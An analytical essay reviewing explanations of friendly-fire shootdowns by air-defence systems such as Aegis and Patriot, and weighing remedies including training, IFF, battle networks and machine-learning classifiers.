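Fogarty's theory of "scenario fulfillment" aboard USS Vincennes is the best-known account of error under stress. Its main evidence is that the crew's reports differed from the data on the ship's tapes. Because the sensors had worked, Fogarty looked for the source of the distortion in the crew.

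This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, objects that Fogarty's team couldn't reconcile the two sets of data and fell back on stress as the explanation. She has a point, because officers made the same mistake in the Navy's later simulator tests, where they were in no danger.

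Stress doesn't explain why one petty officer's mistake reached the captain unchecked. Nor does it explain what happened on USS Stark, whose crew were too relaxed until the last moments. An inquiry that considers only stress will tend to recommend calmer people and no changes to the equipment. Fogarty went further and recommended changes to the displays on USS Vincennes.

### An organisation that amplified its mistake

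Dotterway used the idea of feedback from control theory to study how the ship's organisation handled a mistake after it was made. Negative feedback pushes a system back on course, as a pilot does by moving the rudder against a drift, while positive feedback pushes it further off. She mapped the events of the seven minutes before the shootdown and found that almost every link between them strengthened the belief that the contact was an F-14. The one exception was the officer's call of "possible COMAIR", which was too weak to change anything.

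Several other people could have corrected the errors. Rogers had organised his watch so that senior people would check the air picture, but his air-warfare adviser was busy talking to the force commander by radio. The force commander had no usable live data link, so he knew only what Vincennes reported. David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless and later wrote that he had "wondered aloud in disbelief" when Vincennes announced that it would fire. But he didn't think to ask for another look at the IFF.

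This explains well why the error survived, but Dotterway is less convincing on how it began. She argues that the crew had confused two aircraft because of the reused track number, and she supports this with a statistical comparison of the tapes and the crew's memories. The remembered heights matched the tapes until 06:52 and diverged after that. She took the memories that differed most, added the one recorded query of the other aircraft, and found that together they described a steady descent. She thought this pattern was too consistent for stress to have produced it. But the tapes showed a climb, so selecting the memories that differed most from them was likely to produce a descent, whatever had caused the differences.

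### Practical drift

Stress and time pressure played little part in the loss of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters on 14 April 1994. Two US Air Force F-15s shot them down in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had flown past to identify the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters. Controllers in a US radar aircraft were supposed to be monitoring both the fighters and the Black Hawks.

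Scott Snook, an Army officer, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and blamed what he called "practical drift", the gradual departure of units' practice from the written rules. During three fairly quiet years, each unit had adapted the rules to suit its own work. Inside the zone, for instance, the Army helicopters used a different radio frequency and IFF code from those the fighters expected. These habits did no harm until the units met, when each assumed that the other was following the original rules.

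Something similar may have happened on USS Gettysburg, where several sailors knew that IFF often failed but the watch on duty assumed it was working. Ding describes another case on the McCain, whose captain didn't understand some of the steering system's automated functions and so had got used to running it in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

Nearly every organisation drifts from its written rules, and some departures make work safer. So before an accident, an observer who finds a crew ignoring a procedure can't easily tell whether the crew has found a better way of working or one that could kill someone. Snook's theory is most useful as a reason to keep checking what units actually do, especially units that seldom work together.

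### Accidents built into the system

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that there is so little slack between the parts that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Organisations need central control to handle tight coupling, but to handle complexity they need people on the spot who are free to act, and they can't fully have both. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

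If Hawley's account is right, the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits this theory well, because the radar interference, the misunderstood order and the jet that happened to be nearby were each manageable alone.

Gene Rochlin applied similar ideas to Aegis in a 1991 essay, treating the loss of Iran Air 655 as a failure of control in a large military system. Dotterway, who also draws on Perrow, gives an example of how such a system can fail without any part malfunctioning. The designers of Aegis gave up the ability to show a contact's size so that the system could detect targets at great range. This made sense on the open ocean, where Aegis was meant to fight, but not in a strait with heavy airliner traffic.

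Even if such accidents are inevitable, some organisations have been remarkably good at avoiding them. Researchers from a rival school study these "high reliability organisations", such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. They credit the organisations' safety to habits like deferring to experienced operators, learning from small failures, and moving authority up or down as the situation requires. But many of the military operations they studied did not involve combat, so few other goals competed with safety. An air-defence crew can't make itself safe by stopping work, because a missile may be approaching.

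Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often mistaken engagements will happen. They would count as "inevitable" whether they happened once a war or once a century, so the theory is very hard to disprove. It also fits only unforeseen failures. Testers already knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, so that part of the Tornado's loss was predictable.

### Unsafe control from the battery to headquarters

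*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies Nancy Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a matter of control, to the Tornado shootdown. In this model, everyone responsible for part of a system needs a goal, a way to act, feedback on the results, and an accurate picture of what they are controlling, and accidents tend to happen when that picture is wrong.

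McCarthy examined seven levels, from the Patriot battery and the Tornado's crew up to the joint headquarters in Qatar, and found false or doubtful beliefs at most of them. The Patriot crew believed Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft. The Tornado's crew believed their IFF was working. Their air wing believed somebody would tell the pilots if it failed in flight, and the joint headquarters believed checks on the ground were adequate. Each belief would have been fairly safe if the others had been true.

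The analysis also found a weakness unrelated to the power failure that probably disabled the Tornado's IFF. If a ground crew loads IFF codes from a list and then tests the aircraft against the same list, the test can confirm that the equipment works but not that the list is right. McCarthy therefore wanted someone else to check the codes.

This approach is valuable because it shows how many people could have prevented the accident. But McCarthy relied mainly on two published summaries, one British and one American, and had to infer some of the failures from the outcome. For example, the air and land headquarters both had liaison officers. Since the two headquarters failed to coordinate, McCarthy concludes that the officers were ineffective, but can't say why. McCarthy also can't explain why nobody had reported a jet that seems to have answered no IFF queries throughout its mission.

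An analyst who looks for missing safeguards at seven levels will nearly always find some, so a study of a battery that never fired at a friendly aircraft might have produced a similar list.

### The distance between crews and programmers

Ding, a political scientist, traces the errors furthest back, to how the software is bought. He argues that American forces have usually used the "waterfall" method, in which the contractor agrees the requirements, designs the system, builds it and then tests it. Users have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. As a result, displays may be confusing, hazards that a user would have spotted may stay hidden, and known faults may go uncorrected.

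His best evidence on Aegis comes from Matt Jaffe, who worked for RCA, the system's contractor, in the mid-1970s. Jaffe had used similar systems at sea during the Vietnam War, which was unusual at RCA. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and remembers "literally screaming" at his boss about it. After the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 killed 290 people, Admiral Crowe asked the Navy to consider a similar change.

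RCA's managers had some good reasons to refuse the indicator. The display had little room, operators already had plenty to read, and the radar's beam was tall enough to make the calculation less reliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for one. According to Jaffe, the Navy discussed each requirements document with RCA at a single meeting of a few hours, and the officers who came had no operational experience with such systems.

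Ding also cites the failure of a Patriot battery to engage an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it stored one tenth as a binary number that was slightly wrong. After 100 hours of continuous running, its clock was off by about a third of a second, and a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The battery therefore looked for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists had already written a correction but hadn't hurried to install it, because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

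An order to restart the computer every day would have prevented this, so Ding goes too far in saying that a better Army organisation could not have. But to see the need for that order, somebody had to know that crews left the computer running, and the programmers didn't know that.

Slow, rigid purchasing can explain why a fault lasts for years better than it can explain why one crew fires. If other Aegis cruisers had the same displays, the displays alone can't account for what happened on Vincennes. Ding's one favourable comparison is also weak. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, an Air Force software team that worked closely with its users repaired an overloaded flight-planning program within 12 hours. But the program wasn't used to decide whether to shoot, and Ding notes that the example comes from a single mission.

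### Human control in name only

Bode and Watts think the phrase "human error" is part of the problem, because people who use it blame operators for failing at a job nobody could do well. They also think armed forces have, without deciding to, come to accept a very weak form of human control through one upgrade after another.

An American law of 1987 allows ballistic-missile defences to use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision". The law doesn't define the phrase, and Hawley has complained that "a warm body" at the controls is enough to satisfy it. Bode and Watts would require much more of operators, who would have to understand how the system chooses targets, where it tends to fail and what is happening around them, and be able to question its output.

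One objection to requiring someone to deliberate about each target is that missiles leave no time for it. Hawley, on whom Bode and Watts rely heavily, says that intercepting a ballistic missile is "too complex and time-limited" for direct human participation. If he is right, the requirement would let some missiles through.

This reply is convincing when the target is a ballistic missile, but the Patriot batteries in 2003 destroyed two aircraft. The need for speed can justify automatic fire only after someone or something has correctly identified a missile, and in 2003 the identification failed. Bode and Watts insist that control at the moment of use matters most. But when operators have 30 seconds to act, people can probably exercise more control beforehand, by deciding what the computer may classify as a missile and where friendly aircraft will fly.

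They mention in a note that the Air Force's permission rule after the second Patriot shootdown tightened human control, which is an awkward exception to their claim about a spreading norm. They also attribute both the loss of Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns to the complexity of working with machines. That may be true, but a commander can't use it to judge whether his crew trusts its system too much or too little.

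### When is it really the fog of war?

The "fog of war" is a fair explanation when nobody on the crew's side had the missing fact and no reasonable effort could have supplied it in time, but in many of these cases somebody on that side did have it.

| What the crew didn't know | Who knew, or could have found out |
|---|---|
| Vincennes: the airliner was climbing | Anyone who read the height on a console |
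| Vincennes: whether the pilots had heard the warnings | Perhaps air traffic control |
| The Tornado's IFF wasn't answering | Anyone who queried it earlier in the flight and noticed the silence |
| Flight 752 had clearance to leave | The military authorities who gave it, by Iran's account |
| Gettysburg's IFF was unreliable | Several of the ship's own sailors |

The pilots' silence seems to be a clear case of fog, because the captain of Vincennes had no way to find out what they had heard. Dotterway recommended giving ships radios that could reach air traffic controllers, who might have been able to tell him. A navy has to install such radios well before a crew has only three minutes left, so "fog" may excuse the captain without excusing the people who equipped his ship.

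Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect equipment, because no radar can detect a pilot's intentions. Stark's crew knew exactly where the Mirage was and roughly what it could carry, but not what its pilot meant to do.

### Hindsight and missing evidence

All these explanations come from people who knew the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who had learned the outcome of an event rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. An investigator who knows that the contact was an airliner will easily see the signs that it was one.

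Warnings from before an accident are better evidence. Ding found one in a report on weapons testing by the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress. The report came out three weeks after Iran Air 655 was shot down, but the auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988. They found that crews testing Aegis could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of a mock attack. The auditors also examined five other systems, and if they found similar faults in those, the report is weaker evidence because it did little to distinguish Aegis, the system later used to shoot down the airliner, from the others.

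Studying only disasters creates a similar problem. The United States and its allies had 62 Patriot fire units in the 2003 war. Suppose that 30 of them had poor links to headquarters, and that both units that shot down a friendly jet were among the 30. This would be weak evidence that poor links contributed, because it would happen by chance about 23% of the time even if links made no difference. Researchers would also need records from the other 60 units, including the times when a crew doubted a label and held fire. The interviews with Aegis officers in the 1990s are valuable partly because they included incidents that ended harmlessly.

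The number of accidents depends on how an accident is defined. Ding puts the share of Patriot engagements in 2003 that were mistaken at three in twelve, or 25%, while Hawley puts it at 18%. Ding's count includes the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, although the battery launched nothing.

Secrecy probably biases the evidence too. Dotterway had only unclassified sources, and the Navy blacked out many passages of its reports on Stark and Gettysburg. Censors remove what would help an enemy, which often includes details of how equipment works and fails. They have less reason to remove an account of who misread a screen, so a redacted report can make an accident look more like human error than it was.

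The service that lost or fired on the aircraft usually runs the inquiry. Ding, citing an interview with someone who wrote a handbook on military accidents, says that officers on inquiry boards tend to avoid implicating the senior people who buy equipment. He notes that Fogarty's report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which built the equipment. This is a little unfair to Fogarty, who did ask for changes to the equipment, but he didn't ask why RCA had built it that way. Still, only the Navy could have given him access to the ship's tapes and crew.

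Outside critics have their own ties and interests. Leveson supervised the thesis in which McCarthy applied her model. Bode and Watts support a treaty on autonomous weapons and published their report with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. Rogers gave Dotterway several interviews and checked her account before she concluded that the evidence supported him. Jaffe was recalling an argument he had lost nearly half a century earlier.

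## What reduces these errors, and what do networks and machine learning change?

A fall in mistaken engagements doesn't by itself show that a remedy works, because crews may be firing less often and letting more attackers through. Armed forces rarely publish figures for both kinds of error from before and after a change, so the case for most remedies rests on how they ought to work and on the accidents they might have prevented.

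### Longer and harder training

After studying the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the US Army Research Laboratory proposed new training for air-defence crews. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, argued that operators needed much more supervised practice in judging unclear situations.

American officers could qualify to authorise Patriot shots after about eight months, with roughly four months in a course and as little as four months in a unit. Enlisted operators took about nine months to qualify, and more than half of their 19-week course covered maintenance. Israeli officers needed at least 31 months to reach the equivalent post, and they lost their place on alert crews if they failed one of the regular exams. American air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months to qualify to direct en-route traffic on their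 own.

The Israeli total includes at least 16 months of service in a unit, so it overstates the difference in teaching. Israeli courses alone still took about 15 months, including three months of general officer training.

Longer preparation also leaves crews less time in the job once they are qualified. If an officer spends three years with Patriot before the Army reassigns him, eight months of preparation leave 28 months of qualified service, and 31 months leave five. If the Army lengthened the course, it would therefore also have to keep people in the job longer. Hawley and colleagues pointed to Army aviation, where warrant officers spend their careers flying while commissioned officers go on to staff and command posts.

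They also wanted to change training so that crews faced surprises without warning and an expert then explained why each decision was good or bad. Instructors would need a steady supply of new scenarios, because trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start to game it.

Operators also had to learn where the software tends to fail so they could adjust their trust to the situation. An operator might readily accept a "ballistic missile" label but question an "anti-radiation missile" label on a track descending towards a friendly airfield. Hawley and colleagues cited research suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if someone has told them how it fails, though an aid that is right less than 75% of the time may be worse than none. This training requires developers to find and admit the system's weaknesses.

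The 2006 proposals did not include a trial, so they are not evidence that the training works. The Army adopted only some of them. In his 2017 review, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong, adding oversight of decisions to fire, and putting incidents like those of 2003 into training. But courses had not become much longer, and operators still moved on before they were fully proficient. When the Army tested new Patriot software, crews still had similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script.

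Hawley and colleagues had warned of this in 2006. If instructors just add the last accident to the syllabus, it becomes one more drill, and crews may still be unprepared for the next surprise. The later incidents suggest that the Army's changes were too small. They are weaker evidence of whether the full programme would have worked, because the Army never tried it and Hawley doesn't say how many incidents there were.

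Teaching crews to doubt the system could also make them miss attackers. Hawley accepts that people who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed during an attack by many ballistic missiles, so crews must learn when to let the system work. The Army could measure this trade-off by giving crews with and without this training the same unfamiliar scenarios, containing both attackers and friendly aircraft, and counting how many attackers they miss and how many friendly aircraft they engage.

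### Army and Navy policy

In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues argued that an organisation can build automation bias into its rules and training. The Army and the Navy had similar technology, but the Army's Patriot crews learned to trust the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and preferred their decisions to the computer's. They didn't claim that the Navy's approach was safe, since the crew of Vincennes had ignored correct data. Kahn and colleagues recommended that armed forces set standards for how well users must understand a system, and review their policies whenever the technology changes.

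USS Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet a month later. This weakens the simple reading of the comparison, that Army crews trust machines too much and Navy crews too little. The Navy favoured human judgement, yet Gettysburg's crew relied on failing equipment. The case still supports the broader claim that organisations shape these errors, because poor joint training and unreported faults contributed to it.

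The 1991 Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warned sailors that IFF equipment might be "functioning improperly" and advised them to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. Thirty-three years later, according to The Washington Times, the operators who had just come on watch in Gettysburg didn't know that their IFF was malfunctioning. Operators can't learn from a general warning to be sceptical which equipment is faulty on a given night.

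The comparison also rests on very few accidents, and a cruiser differs from a Patriot battery in its crew, its mission and the threats it faces. The raw numbers don't show which policy is safer. Air Force Times cites a chart in the Gettysburg investigation showing that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. The one known shootdown in that campaign can't be compared directly with Patriot's two in eleven, because the 200 are attempted attacks and the eleven are Patriot's own engagements.

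The Army later changed its policy. According to Brookings, by about 2021 its manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews could still choose automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did.

This rule depends on the system's label, so it would not necessarily have saved either of the jets that Patriot shot down in 2003. The system had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and had reported a ballistic missile where the F/A-18 was flying. Manual approval may not help much either. In the Center for Naval Analyses' account of the F/A-18 shootdown, which Brookings quotes, an operator approved the system's recommendation without independently checking it. A crew that must approve every shot at a cruise missile may also be too slow during a large attack.

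### Tighter criteria, return corridors and better IFF

Narrower criteria for calling a track a missile address one cause of the Tornado's loss, but they also make the system more likely to miss an unusual missile. Suppose broad criteria catch 99% of missiles and wrongly label 0.1% of friendly flights as missiles, while tight criteria catch 90% and wrongly label 0.01%. Over 41,000 friendly flights, the tight criteria would prevent about 37 false labels. If crews fire at everything the system labels a missile, and missing a missile is ten times as bad as hitting a friendly aircraft, the tight criteria are better as long as the enemy fires fewer than about 41 missiles. Under these assumptions, the tight criteria would have been better in 2003, when Iraq fired 23 missiles, but the broad criteria would be better against an enemy that fired hundreds.

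A force should therefore reset its criteria for each war and change them if the enemy's weapons differ from those expected. This takes good intelligence and software that engineers can alter quickly. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a change for Patriot.

Return corridors can help a crew identify a friendly jet without its transponder, but only if the crew understands the air plan, which Gettysburg's did not. Planners can also route aircraft around missile batteries, though this uses some extra fuel and time. If crews hesitate to fire at anything in a corridor, an enemy who discovers the corridor can use it, so commanders have to keep changing the routes and informing every unit.

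Mode 5 replaced Mode 4, the encrypted IFF that performed poorly in 2003. In its fuller form, a Mode 5 reply includes the aircraft's position, which helps the crew match it to the right track. The reply is hard to imitate, so a crew that accepts it as proof that an aircraft is friendly runs little risk of letting an attacker through.

More reliable IFF also makes a contact that doesn't reply look more suspicious. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft for every missile, and missiles never reply. If one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer, a silent contact has a 67% chance of being a missile. If better equipment cuts the failures to one in 200, the chance rises to 95%. Only a tenth as many friendly aircraft fail to answer, but crews are more likely to fire at them. Better military IFF does not help crews identify airliners.

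Reporting faults is probably the cheapest of these remedies. A ship could list its unreliable equipment at every change of watch and send the list to the rest of the group, so that a crew with faulty IFF would treat the lack of a reply as only weak evidence that a contact is hostile. Some crews would then wait longer before firing at a real missile, but they would be responding correctly to the evidence they had.

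Air traffic control centres already take small failures this seriously. One manager told Hawley and colleagues that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen "noticeable" incidents a day at his centre.

### Who may start or stop an engagement

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how word of a friendly-fire incident spread through command channels while the ship could still fire. One remedy would be to let anyone who sees a friendly symbol suspend engagement of that track for a few seconds.

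Such a pause makes almost no difference when the target is a jet that is minutes away, but the crew must launch within 63 seconds of detecting the sea-skimming missile in the earlier time budget. A ten-second pause that starts at 50 seconds leaves three seconds to launch, and one that starts at 55 seconds runs past the deadline. The system could show the time remaining and block any pause that would use it up. It would also need to accept pause orders only from known users, or an enemy could fake a plea to stop shooting.

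Armed forces disagree about who should give permission to fire. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took that authority away from the batteries, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied. Some American officers now want to give lower-level units more authority. Air University's *Epic Fury*, named after the 2026 American operation against Iran, summarises papers by students who recommend this for engaging drones because they fear central control is too slow during a mass attack.

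The arithmetic supports that concern. If a headquarters takes 30 seconds to answer each request, 40 requests take 20 minutes, while a slow drone detected at 53 kilometres arrives in 18 minutes. But the papers propose changes without testing them, and letting a unit fire without asking removes a chance for someone else to recognise a friendly aircraft. Commanders could reduce that risk by delegating authority only over small, slow contacts in areas where no friendly drones are flying.

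### What the Army's new network does

A Patriot battery in 2003 relied largely on its own radar. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects Patriot radars, other air-surveillance radars and Patriot launchers in one network. Crews in its command posts see a combined air picture and can direct sensors and launchers at other sites.

The benefit depends on what the units share. If two radars share their measurements, a computer can compare them, which could expose a false track like the one Hawley blames for the loss of the F/A-18. One radar may also keep following an aircraft that another has lost, so the crew still knows where it came from. If the units share only the word "hostile", the other crews receive a conclusion without any new evidence.

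The most detailed public test results are old and show poor performance. They come from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them. During most of the sustained operations in a 2016 trial, workstations displayed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying. The system had significant problems with duplicate tracks and could not operate effectively on Link 16. Soldiers also had trouble coordinating with the people who had authority to identify and engage targets.

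Reliability was just as bad. The system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a mission-ending failure, against a requirement of 90%. At a constant failure rate, that means a failure about every 26 hours, when the requirement allowed one about every four weeks. Workstations froze, and half of the repairs took more than about 13 minutes, which DOT&E warned could cause several failed engagements. When a relay failed, crews could not use the radar or launcher connected to it. The false tracks could also have led to mistaken engagements, so at this stage the network could have made both errors more common.

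The Army put its production decision on hold and continued development. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* describes a fuller test between August 2021 and October 2022, with simulations, live aircraft and three missile flights. DOT&E judged the testing adequate but classified the results. The Army received approval for full-rate production in April 2023, but in the following year's report DOT&E still asked it to correct deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections. The public can't tell whether any of these deficiencies involved misidentification.

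Later accounts are more favourable. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* reports that on 2 October 2025 soldiers used IBCS successfully against two manoeuvring cruise missiles in the final flight of a follow-on operational test. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) gives the contractor's claim of 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015.

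Thirty-two successes are good evidence that the system can guide an interception. But even if the tests were a random sample of realistic conditions, a failure rate as high as 9% would be consistent with them. The period also includes the 2016 trial, in which workstations froze and showed aircraft that did not exist, so the system could have a perfect flight record despite such faults. Tests in which the crew is supposed to shoot down a target also can't measure how often the crew would fire at a friendly jet.

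Testing will get harder as the Army adds equipment. In April 2025, DOT&E published a classified assessment of a new radar for the network, and more tests are due before the Army sends it to Guam. DOT&E also reports gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test long-range weapons that depend on networks.

### How a wrong identity spreads

If ten batteries watch a friendly aircraft and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of labelling it hostile, the chance that at least one will do so is about 1%. If a shared computer with the same error rate chooses the label for all ten, the chance falls to 0.1%, but when the computer is wrong, all ten crews see the same wrong label.

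The aircraft may therefore be safer with the network, even if the network makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch. With separate systems, a neighbouring crew might see the aircraft marked "friendly" and object. On a shared display, ten crews may seem to have confirmed an identity that they all got from one faulty reply. Designers could reduce this danger by showing who or what assigned each identity, when, and on what evidence. They could also keep a conflicting report visible when the computer merges two tracks.

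In *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, Laird argues that unconnected national air pictures caused the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait. He says the Kuwaiti operators followed their procedures. But he cites no investigation, and he assumes ground operators fired. If a fighter pilot did, a shared picture could have prevented the losses only if it had reached the pilot's cockpit or controller.

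Laird argues that batteries that can't see each other's engagements may both fire at the same missile, leaving fewer interceptors for the next one. This argument doesn't depend on what happened over Kuwait. A network can assign the target to the battery with the better shot. If the network keeps working during an attack, it can save friendly aircraft and stop more attackers.

### What machine learning could add

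The older systems label aircraft using rules people wrote, whereas machine-learning software derives its rules from labelled examples, such as thousands of radar returns or camera images of drones, birds and aeroplanes. Manufacturers already sell drone detectors that use machine learning, but armed forces have disclosed little about which models help their crews classify aircraft, or how often those models are right.

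Official material from 2025 and 2026 describes plans more than results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) refers to plans for "extensive use of AI" in joint warfare. A student paper that Air University summarises recommends AI to speed up air planning, which happens hours before anyone has to identify a contact. Neither source shows that a model can reliably identify which contacts a crew should shoot.

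Drones are the strongest case for using these models, because radar and IFF do so little to identify them. If software recognises a drone flying at 50 metres per second from 20 kilometres away instead of 10, the crew gains 200 seconds to point a camera at the drone or ask nearby units whether it is theirs.

Software can also check many tracks at once. A crew that takes 30 seconds to examine each contact needs ten minutes for 20 of them, but only two and a half if a model can safely rule out 15. A model could compare each contact with flight schedules, earlier traffic and broadcast positions, and warn the crew if a supposed attacker is climbing like an airliner. Some of this needs only ordinary software, which is easier to inspect than a machine-learning model.

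### Why nobody can know the accuracy in advance

Attackers are rare, so there are few examples for training or testing a model. If a model had correctly identified all nine of the missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 28%. To show with 95% confidence that a model wrongly labels fewer than one friendly flight in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 flights without a mistake. Even that many would be too few if they were mostly the same aircraft flying the same routes.

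An enemy can also introduce drones that a model was not trained to recognise. Suppose the model recognises 99% of familiar drones but only half of a new type. If one drone in five is new, the model's overall success rate falls to 89%, and the crew may not find out until some drones have got through. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at a United Nations institute, who points out that a battlefield always varies more than the data used to build a system.

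Deception is a worse problem because the enemy chooses the model's inputs. A model may be right 99% of the time in tests and still fail on one combination of speed, height and shape. An enemy who discovers that combination will use it for every attack, so average accuracy on past data is then almost useless for predicting how the model will perform in the next raid.

Simulations can supply many more attacks than real flights, and DOT&E says live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible. But a simulated drone behaves as its programmers expect, so it is a poor guide to tactics they haven't imagined. Simulations also need checking against real tests. In 2023 DOT&E could not properly assess the effectiveness of the new Army radar because its simulation tools were immature and unaccredited.

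### Advice that a crew cannot check

Suppose a display shows a 97% chance that a contact is hostile. If developers trained the model on data in which half the contacts were hostile, but only one in a thousand is hostile where the crew is working, the same evidence implies a chance of about 3%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true proportion, but in a war it changes from hour to hour. An operator with 30 seconds to decide can't work out which proportion the model assumed.

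An operator can check a camera image, or a note that the identity rests only on a missing IFF reply, and so has a reason to agree or disagree with the software. If it shows just a percentage, he can only obey or ignore it. Brookings similarly recommends that displays convey the possibility of error without adding to the operator's mental load.

Another option is to use a model mainly to flag shots that may be mistaken. Suppose it flags 80% of proposed shots at friendly aircraft and 2% of proposed shots at missiles. In the earlier example of 41 false alarms and nine missiles, it would flag about 33 of the mistaken shots and probably none of the correct ones. The crew would still have to decide what to do after each warning, and an enemy who learned to trigger the warnings could use them to delay a defence.

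Armed forces will also need to find out how crews respond to the advice. DOT&E wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and says surveys are often the only way to do it. But surveys won't show whether operators trust a model too much. To find that out, testers could plant errors, marking some friendly aircraft as hostile and some attackers as friendly, and count how many of each the crew catches before time runs out.
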